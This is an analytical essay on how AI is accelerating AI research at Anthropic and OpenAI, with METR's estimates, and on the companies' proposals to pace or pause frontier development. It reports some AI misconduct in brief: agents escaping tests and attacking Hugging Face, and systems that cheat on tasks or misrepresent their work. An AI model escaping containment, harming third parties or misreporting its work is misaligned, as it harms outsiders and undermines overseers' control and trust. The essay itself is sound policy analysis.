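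The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week writing code and half deciding what to build and checking the results. If AI makes only the writing eight times as fast, each project takes 50% + 6% = 56% as long as before. The engineer then finishes about 1.8 times as many projects and, if each needs as much code as before, merges about 1.8 times as much code. An eightfold increase would require AI to have taken over much of the deciding and checking, or engineers to be merging code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

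Some of the increase is certainly work that would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save anyone four years of research, because nobody would otherwise have made them.

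More code also creates more work for the people who review it. More broadly, OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that as agents take over some of its researchers' tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly limit progress. Still, METR argues in a note that the eightfold rise makes it plausible that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive as they would be without AI.

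### How much work do the agents do?

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams about their productivity. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra low-priority work. But respondents had to imagine how they would have done without AI, and earlier METR research had found that developers can overestimate how much it helps them. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

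Even if an answer of four were accurate, research would be less than four times as fast, because the staff share a limited supply of chips. In Greenblatt's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.55, four times the labour on the same chips makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast.

According to OpenAI's measurements, its agents ran for less total time before June 2026 than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures are good evidence that researchers find agents useful, but they don't measure how much the agents accomplish, because an hour spent on a hopeless idea counts as much as an hour in which an agent finds a bug.

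The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its compute had grown too, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed. A less formal sign is that researchers now ask one another for less help. Posts to one of the main internal support channels have fallen, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

A more direct measure is the share of work that AI does by itself, with people supervising only at a high level. According to Chan and colleagues, that share of Anthropic's research and development work rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This can't be converted directly into a speed-up, because the share can rise when AI does new work as well as when it replaces human work. If a team had 100 tasks and AI handled one of them, adding 34 new tasks that AI also handled would raise its share to 26%, while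 people still did the other 99.

People also remain closely involved in the work, according to OpenAI's data. They intervened at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

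### Tests of research skill

The most dramatic result comes from a test Anthropic has repeated, in which Claude speeds up a small training program. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task stayed the same, so the models can be compared fairly, and they improved very substantially at this kind of work. But the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was. Engineers have already optimised the code for real training runs, so Anthropic warns against concluding that Claude could make frontier training 52 times as fast.

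The project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one tested a wider range of skills, since the agents had to come up with their own experiments. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%.

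The agents worked for 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did. This matters more for judging their skill than their usefulness, because the compute for the whole project cost only about $18,000, or a little over $22 per agent-hour. A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. The agents were very good at raising a score that people had defined, but a method that raises one score doesn't always work elsewhere.

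Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It picked 129 moments from sessions in which its researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, each a point where the researcher had taken a detour. It gave various models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. In November 2025 it preferred the best model's proposal 51% of the time, and by April 2026 it preferred Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

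Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so a model could do well just by suggesting something else. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would make the better choice at least half the time only if the researcher went wrong in more than two-thirds of all decisions, which is unlikely at a leading AI company. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models' judgement has improved, but a researcher who always followed the model's advice would probably do worse.

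METR's time horizons cover more models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about sevenfold growth a year. In November, a METR report on the skills that matter for AI research put the doubling time at about 110 days, which is about tenfold growth a year. By then, public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

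This looks like an acceleration, but the choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its tasks and testing methods in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a larger change than the one between January and November. The new tasks have answers that can be checked, unlike much of research. A time horizon measures what a model can do by itself, but a company might gain much more or less from the same model depending on how its staff use it.

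### METR's estimate of the overall pace

METR tried to measure progress itself in its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation from the companies it evaluates.

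The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single scale of capability from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
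| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Results from unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. The lower result for all developers is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

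The index also consists mostly of well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work. The growing use of reinforcement learning suggests that training may have shifted towards tasks computers can score. If so, scores on such tasks might accelerate more than general ability does.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Tadepalli puts AI's current share below half. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

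Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. It said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely heavily on its judgement. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

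### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If training compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of roughly four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up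 the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from their internal models, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But the calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. With the same assumptions and no allowance for harder ideas, progress 1.3 times as fast as before would require only about 2.6 times the labour, and progress three times as fast would require 25 times. Almost any number staff reported would have fallen in that range. If algorithms contributed more than half of the earlier progress, as Kaplan's account suggests, the required gain in labour would be smaller.

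### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

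In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. The private version of its risk report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

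In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It stated that it was not basing this on what it had observed from current models. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without agreeing that AI had already doubled its pace.

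Cotra reads the METR assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. This is plausible, but METR's figure does not quite settle it, because the policy is about overall capabilities and METR was most confident about well-specified tasks. It also matters how much of the speedup AI caused. If progress doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.8 from 2. An expectation gives earlier warning than a measurement, but it is even harder for outsiders to check.

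### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Progress can double in speed without the acceleration being self-sustaining, and Anthropic's supply of compute was still growing quickly. Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual increase had been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and was rising.

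These percentages compound, so the gap between 9% and 15% per point is larger than it first appears. Over 15 points, chosen only as an example, a gain of 9% per point would make researchers about 3.6 times as productive, and a gain of 15% would make them about 8.1 times as productive. The estimate depends heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity. If the true gain over those 15 points were twofold, it would work out to about 5% per point, while a tenfold gain would work out to about 17%, which is above the threshold.

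Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough and say it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues also think the gains are not yet large enough to sustain acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. Cotra's tenfold estimate would be a reason to expect a return above 9% today, but for the reasons above, it would not independently confirm the staff reports. A higher return could still fall if experiments or another input became scarce.

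### What researchers expect next

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements were made. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may have seen stronger evidence, but their employers' plans also depend on rapid progress.

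The sample can't show what the whole field believes. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the path participants described, in which AI would progress from assisting researchers to handling parts of projects and then to running whole research cycles. Four participants suggested tracking this by the length of tasks AI could manage, from one or two hours at the time to projects of more than 40 hours. Little more than a year later, METR's November figure was 27 hours, over halfway to 40.

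In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Clark saw a greater than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd's more aggressive extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

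These dates depend on whether models acquire the judgement that people still supply. Chan and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Anthropic thinks judgement may improve as other skills that models once lacked have. It also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could speed up research a great deal even if people still chose every direction, because they could spend nearly all their time choosing and leave the rest to Claude.

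## What have AI companies proposed, and do they mean it?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to slow frontier AI development while they kept developing it quickly themselves. Most of these proposals depend on rivals or governments acting too. Both companies have also unilaterally interrupted or postponed some training. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access and adopted a two-week wait before a new model may help improve later ones. Companies would probably behave this way if they wanted the whole industry to slow down but did not want to fall behind their rivals.

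The idea of a pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab did. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

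### The proposals of June to September

On 4 June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It said this would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic "expected" that it would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It promised to research verification methods and organise discussions about them. It did not offer to pause first, because a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead.

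Anthropic had asked for the ability to pause, which did not yet exist, so it broke no promise by continuing its work. Some accounts made the request sound bolder than it was, including Fortune (2026), which reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause".

The next proposal came from employees. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is needed because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By early August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

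The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this was why so many people could sign it, including those who doubted that the time for action had come. He also quotes a count from the first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. These figures are a poor measure of how many employees agreed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

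Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its endorsement, OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement's wording was too soft. The phrase "emerging risks", for example, could mean either models that break out of their test environments or machines that replace humanity.

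The first kind of risk had already appeared that July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

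September brought two essays by people at the top of the industry. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* discussed recursive self-improvement, and Willison noted that it came out on the same day as OpenAI's figures on how much work its agents were doing. Amodei cited it as evidence that the process was starting across the industry. In his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he said that this acceleration and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

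1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman had already raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival labs at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On the day the essay appeared, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with its proposals. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training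 environment.

### The proposals of November

In late November, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with a shared measure of capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this into a company proposal in a 30 November OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

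OpenAI has proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

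Amodei published his second essay on the same day. Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose speed limits, so that no company reached full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the frontier in general. He also announced two measures that Anthropic was taking by itself:

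- The company will observe a 14-day waiting period after training any model that "advances the frontier". Amodei calls this an experiment.
- Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model for six weeks or more, chiefly so that it can secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

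| Date in 2026 | Author | Request | Condition | Action taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic | An option to slow or pause | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same | Research on verification |
| 28 July | Staff of several companies | US support for an international effort to build pacing tools | None, since it asks only for preparation | None |
| 12 September | Amodei | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then worldwide | None for the first step; rivals and governments for the others | Embedded evaluators |
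| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | Agreed limits on capability relative to people | Other labs accept them | Training pauses in August and September, before the proposal |
| 30 November | Amodei | A law based on five principles | Congress passes it | 14-day wait and six-week delay |

### Is pausing the goal or the thing to avoid?

Amodei's second essay is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. In November, Amodei wrote that he *continued* to think stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", so presumably he had thought so in June as well.

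"Infeasible" is the easier word to explain. Anthropic acknowledged in June that nobody could yet verify a pause, and that the equipment and trust needed for arms control agreements had taken decades to build. Someone could want the option of a pause and still believe it won't be available in time.

"Undesirable" is a stronger claim. Amodei's reasons for it are good ones against an American company stopping alone or everyone stopping forever, but they are much weaker against the verified, temporary pause that Anthropic described. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but the June conditions would require developers in several countries to stop together. He says that AI will bring great benefits, but a temporary pause would only delay them. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Even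 if he is right, developers may need a pause to work out how to do it.

The two November proposals also restrict different things, with OpenAI's limiting the level of capability and Amodei's limiting how fast it rises. Under OpenAI's plan, labs could race to the next limit as fast as they liked but would have to stop there if their safeguards weren't ready. That would be a pause, even if OpenAI called it something else. Amodei's speed limit wouldn't require anyone to stop at a particular level. A government could adopt both rules. OpenAI's plan roughly covers what would trigger and lift a pause, but it leaves out who would decide, which Anthropic counts among the things a credible pause must specify.

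Critics who want a longer slowdown also see too little international coordination in Amodei's plan. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that the right choices within the United States could make the risks "very small" without much of it. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

### Reasons for suspicion

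The simplest accusation against Anthropic is hypocrisy. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that the company warns that self-improving AI could end humanity but races ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, as quoted by Outlook Business. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said that Anthropic was promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take" ahead of its share sale.

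Other critics doubted the warning itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was among the sceptics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish such a warning, because it also serves as an advertisement. In the June essay that raised the prospect of losing control of AI, Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, which investors might remember better than the warning.

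The timing adds to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before the June essay. The second Amodei essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of that essay, having dipped below their $83 launch price the week before.

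This is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic was preparing or completing its flotation from June to November, so almost anything it published in those months would have come close to some step in the process. Warning buyers that the company may have to stop making its main product would also probably discourage them from buying shares. The rise in the share price is perhaps stronger evidence. A rise over one morning can have many causes, but investors evidently did not think the new measures would cost the company much.

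Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also argues that even if nobody is lying, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei says Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify encouraging the race. Anthropic claims to have given up revenue for its principles, but he says it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

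Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, proposed a test of sincerity in June, which Willison reproduced. The lab with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access to it. Howard does not want AI to slow down, but he argued that a leading lab that does could start with itself. He said Anthropic was doing the opposite by keeping its best model for such research and hindering others. Howard also said that under his rule the frontier would not advance "by definition", which is wrong because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. But the rule would stop a leader from using its lead to get further ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very mild version of this restriction.

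### Why a sincere company might keep racing

The usual reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that the companies face a coordination problem. Suppose two labs can each slow down or race. Each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' situation.

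Now suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2 points, because the winner might lose control of what it built. A lab would still race if it expected its rival to race. But if it were sure its rival was slowing down, it would slow down too, since 3 points are better than 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company with these preferences would say more or less what Anthropic said in June, and it would keep racing until someone made verification possible.

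So the company's offer could be sincere even though it is racing today. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same conditional promise, expecting that nobody would ever meet the condition. The difference would appear only after verification became possible. Reliable verification might be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would also need penalties, or detection so fast that cheating gained them little.

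So the best evidence of whether a company means what it says is its work on the condition itself. A company that hoped never to slow down would have no reason to make slowing down easier. Anthropic's decision to give METR's evaluators access is therefore better evidence than any of the essays. METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed went beyond what Anthropic had said about its current models. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had redacted less of the reasoning.

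The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists "regulatory capture", in which big companies obtain rules that suit them and burden their competitors, among the objections to the July statement. A company seeking such rules would normally want one federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected anyone who complied from lawsuits. But Amodei wants the proposed law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he says that following it should not shield a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of him, strongly agrees on both points.

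### Why can't the companies just agree?

The July signatories asked Washington for help with something that a handful of companies can't arrange by themselves, in large part because of competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price fixing is the standard example, but companies can also harm customers by agreeing not to improve their products too quickly. A company may decide independently to slow down, but agreeing with its competitors to do so creates a legal risk.

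Four consumers made this argument in a suit filed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all subscribers in the country. They claim that a coordinated slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

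The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, which *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) lists in order. Amodei wrote that some conversations between labs would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

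These are allegations, and the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Rival executives can say they share a goal without agreeing to act on it, and Amodei's essay did not set a rate of progress for them to accept. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that some American specialists in competition law also fear that a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement.

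If AI companies agreed to slow development, their good intentions might not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An agreement on common safety tests is easier to defend than one on how fast to improve products, because common tests need not reduce competition.

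The suit does not allege that the companies faked their concern about safety. The case is stronger if they meant what they said, because subscribers would have lost nothing if the companies had only pretended to agree on a slowdown.

Antitrust law leaves the companies two safer courses, which helps explain the form of their proposals. They can act alone, as Anthropic did with its waiting period, or ask the government to act. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A sincere company would want an antitrust waiver so that it could make a binding agreement. An insincere company could use the lack of a waiver as an excuse for years, unless a government granted one.

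### How much have they given up?

Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than statements, provided that it would not have taken them anyway. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. But the company delayed only one stage of development and could continue its experiments and post-training in the meantime, so it may have lost less than six weeks. It also spent some of the time protecting its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets.

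The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, since a company can probably fill two weeks with testing that it ought to do anyway. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. A company can honestly ask for a stricter rule than it follows alone, because a long wait sets it back much less when rivals have to wait too.

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But both of its pauses followed escapes by its own agents, and a company whose software has attacked a third party has legal and commercial reasons to stop and find out why. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro service to preserve capacity for existing ones. There is no evidence that the shortage motivated the pause, but chips not being used for training can serve customers,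 which would have offset some of the loss from pausing. The pauses are fair evidence that OpenAI will stop after something goes wrong, but not much evidence that it would stop beforehand.

These actions make it hard to believe that the proposals are only marketing, but they don't show that either company would give up its place at the frontier. Anthropic's leaders probably would accept a slowdown that also bound their rivals. Amodei is open about the appeal, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The evidence that OpenAI would accept one is weaker, because it has proposed limits without yet saying where any of them should be set.

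### Self-serving proposals can still be right

Amodei's phrase could appear in the consumers' complaint as easily as in an essay on safety. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position is convenient for the leading companies, and it may also be the only kind they would accept. Even if Anthropic wanted a waiting period solely to stay ahead, evaluators would have the same number of days to find a dangerous flaw in the new model. A sincere company could also propose a rule that achieved nothing.

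Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word. Only Anthropic and a few evaluators have seen most of the evidence about how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, so the company's interests are a good reason to want more people to see it. Those interests are also a reason to read any rule closely. For instance, the 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so whoever decides which models qualify can decide whether anyone has to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how to measure capability, and each may prefer a measure on which its own models have more room to grow.

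The general case for slowing down does not depend on trusting Altman or Amodei. The main argument is that automated research could improve AI faster than anyone can learn to control it. Soares and Lifland want stronger restrictions than any frontier company has proposed, and the 2023 letter called for a pause when the leading labs had no interest in one.

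## Why would faster research strengthen the case for a pause?

Some of the work that makes AI safe takes the same time however fast AI research goes. If that research sped up, capabilities would advance further while people were doing this work. The argument for a pause has four steps:

1. Some safety research, most law-making and much of society's adaptation to new technology run at human speed.
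2. If AI systems did most AI research, capabilities would advance at machine speed.
3. So the faster the research, the further capabilities advance during any given piece of human-speed work.
4. So extra calendar time becomes more valuable as research speeds up.

If capability progress became ten times as fast, as Chan and colleagues calculate could happen about a year and a half after full automation, a six-month safety programme would span as much progress as five years bring at today's pace. That is roughly the gap between the models of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and those of late 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a six-month programme there already spans what used to be a year of progress.

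The fourth step also assumes that the earliest safety work is the most useful. Suppose models will become dangerous after five more years of progress at today's pace. If the pace stays the same, people have five years for safety work, and an extra year adds a fifth to that. If the pace rises tenfold, they have six months, and an extra year triples that. The assumption makes the extra year worth more in the second case, and it seems likely to hold because people usually start with the most obvious problems. But if the work is worthless until someone finishes it, even three times as long might be too short.

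The argument supports slowing progress as well as halting it completely. Slowing progress from ten times today's pace to twice today's pace would cut the five years to one.

### Which work can't be hurried?

Anthropic gives examples of what greater intelligence can't speed up. Learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, and an election can't come sooner than the constitution allows. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Legislators could use AI to draft a bill in an afternoon, but they would still have to persuade one another to pass it.

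AI research involves much less waiting. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

The gap matters most where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose that designing either one takes a year and a vaccination campaign takes another year. If AI cuts the design time to a month, responding to a single virus takes 13 months rather than 24. But an attacker could now design twelve viruses a year, and each vaccination campaign would still take a year.

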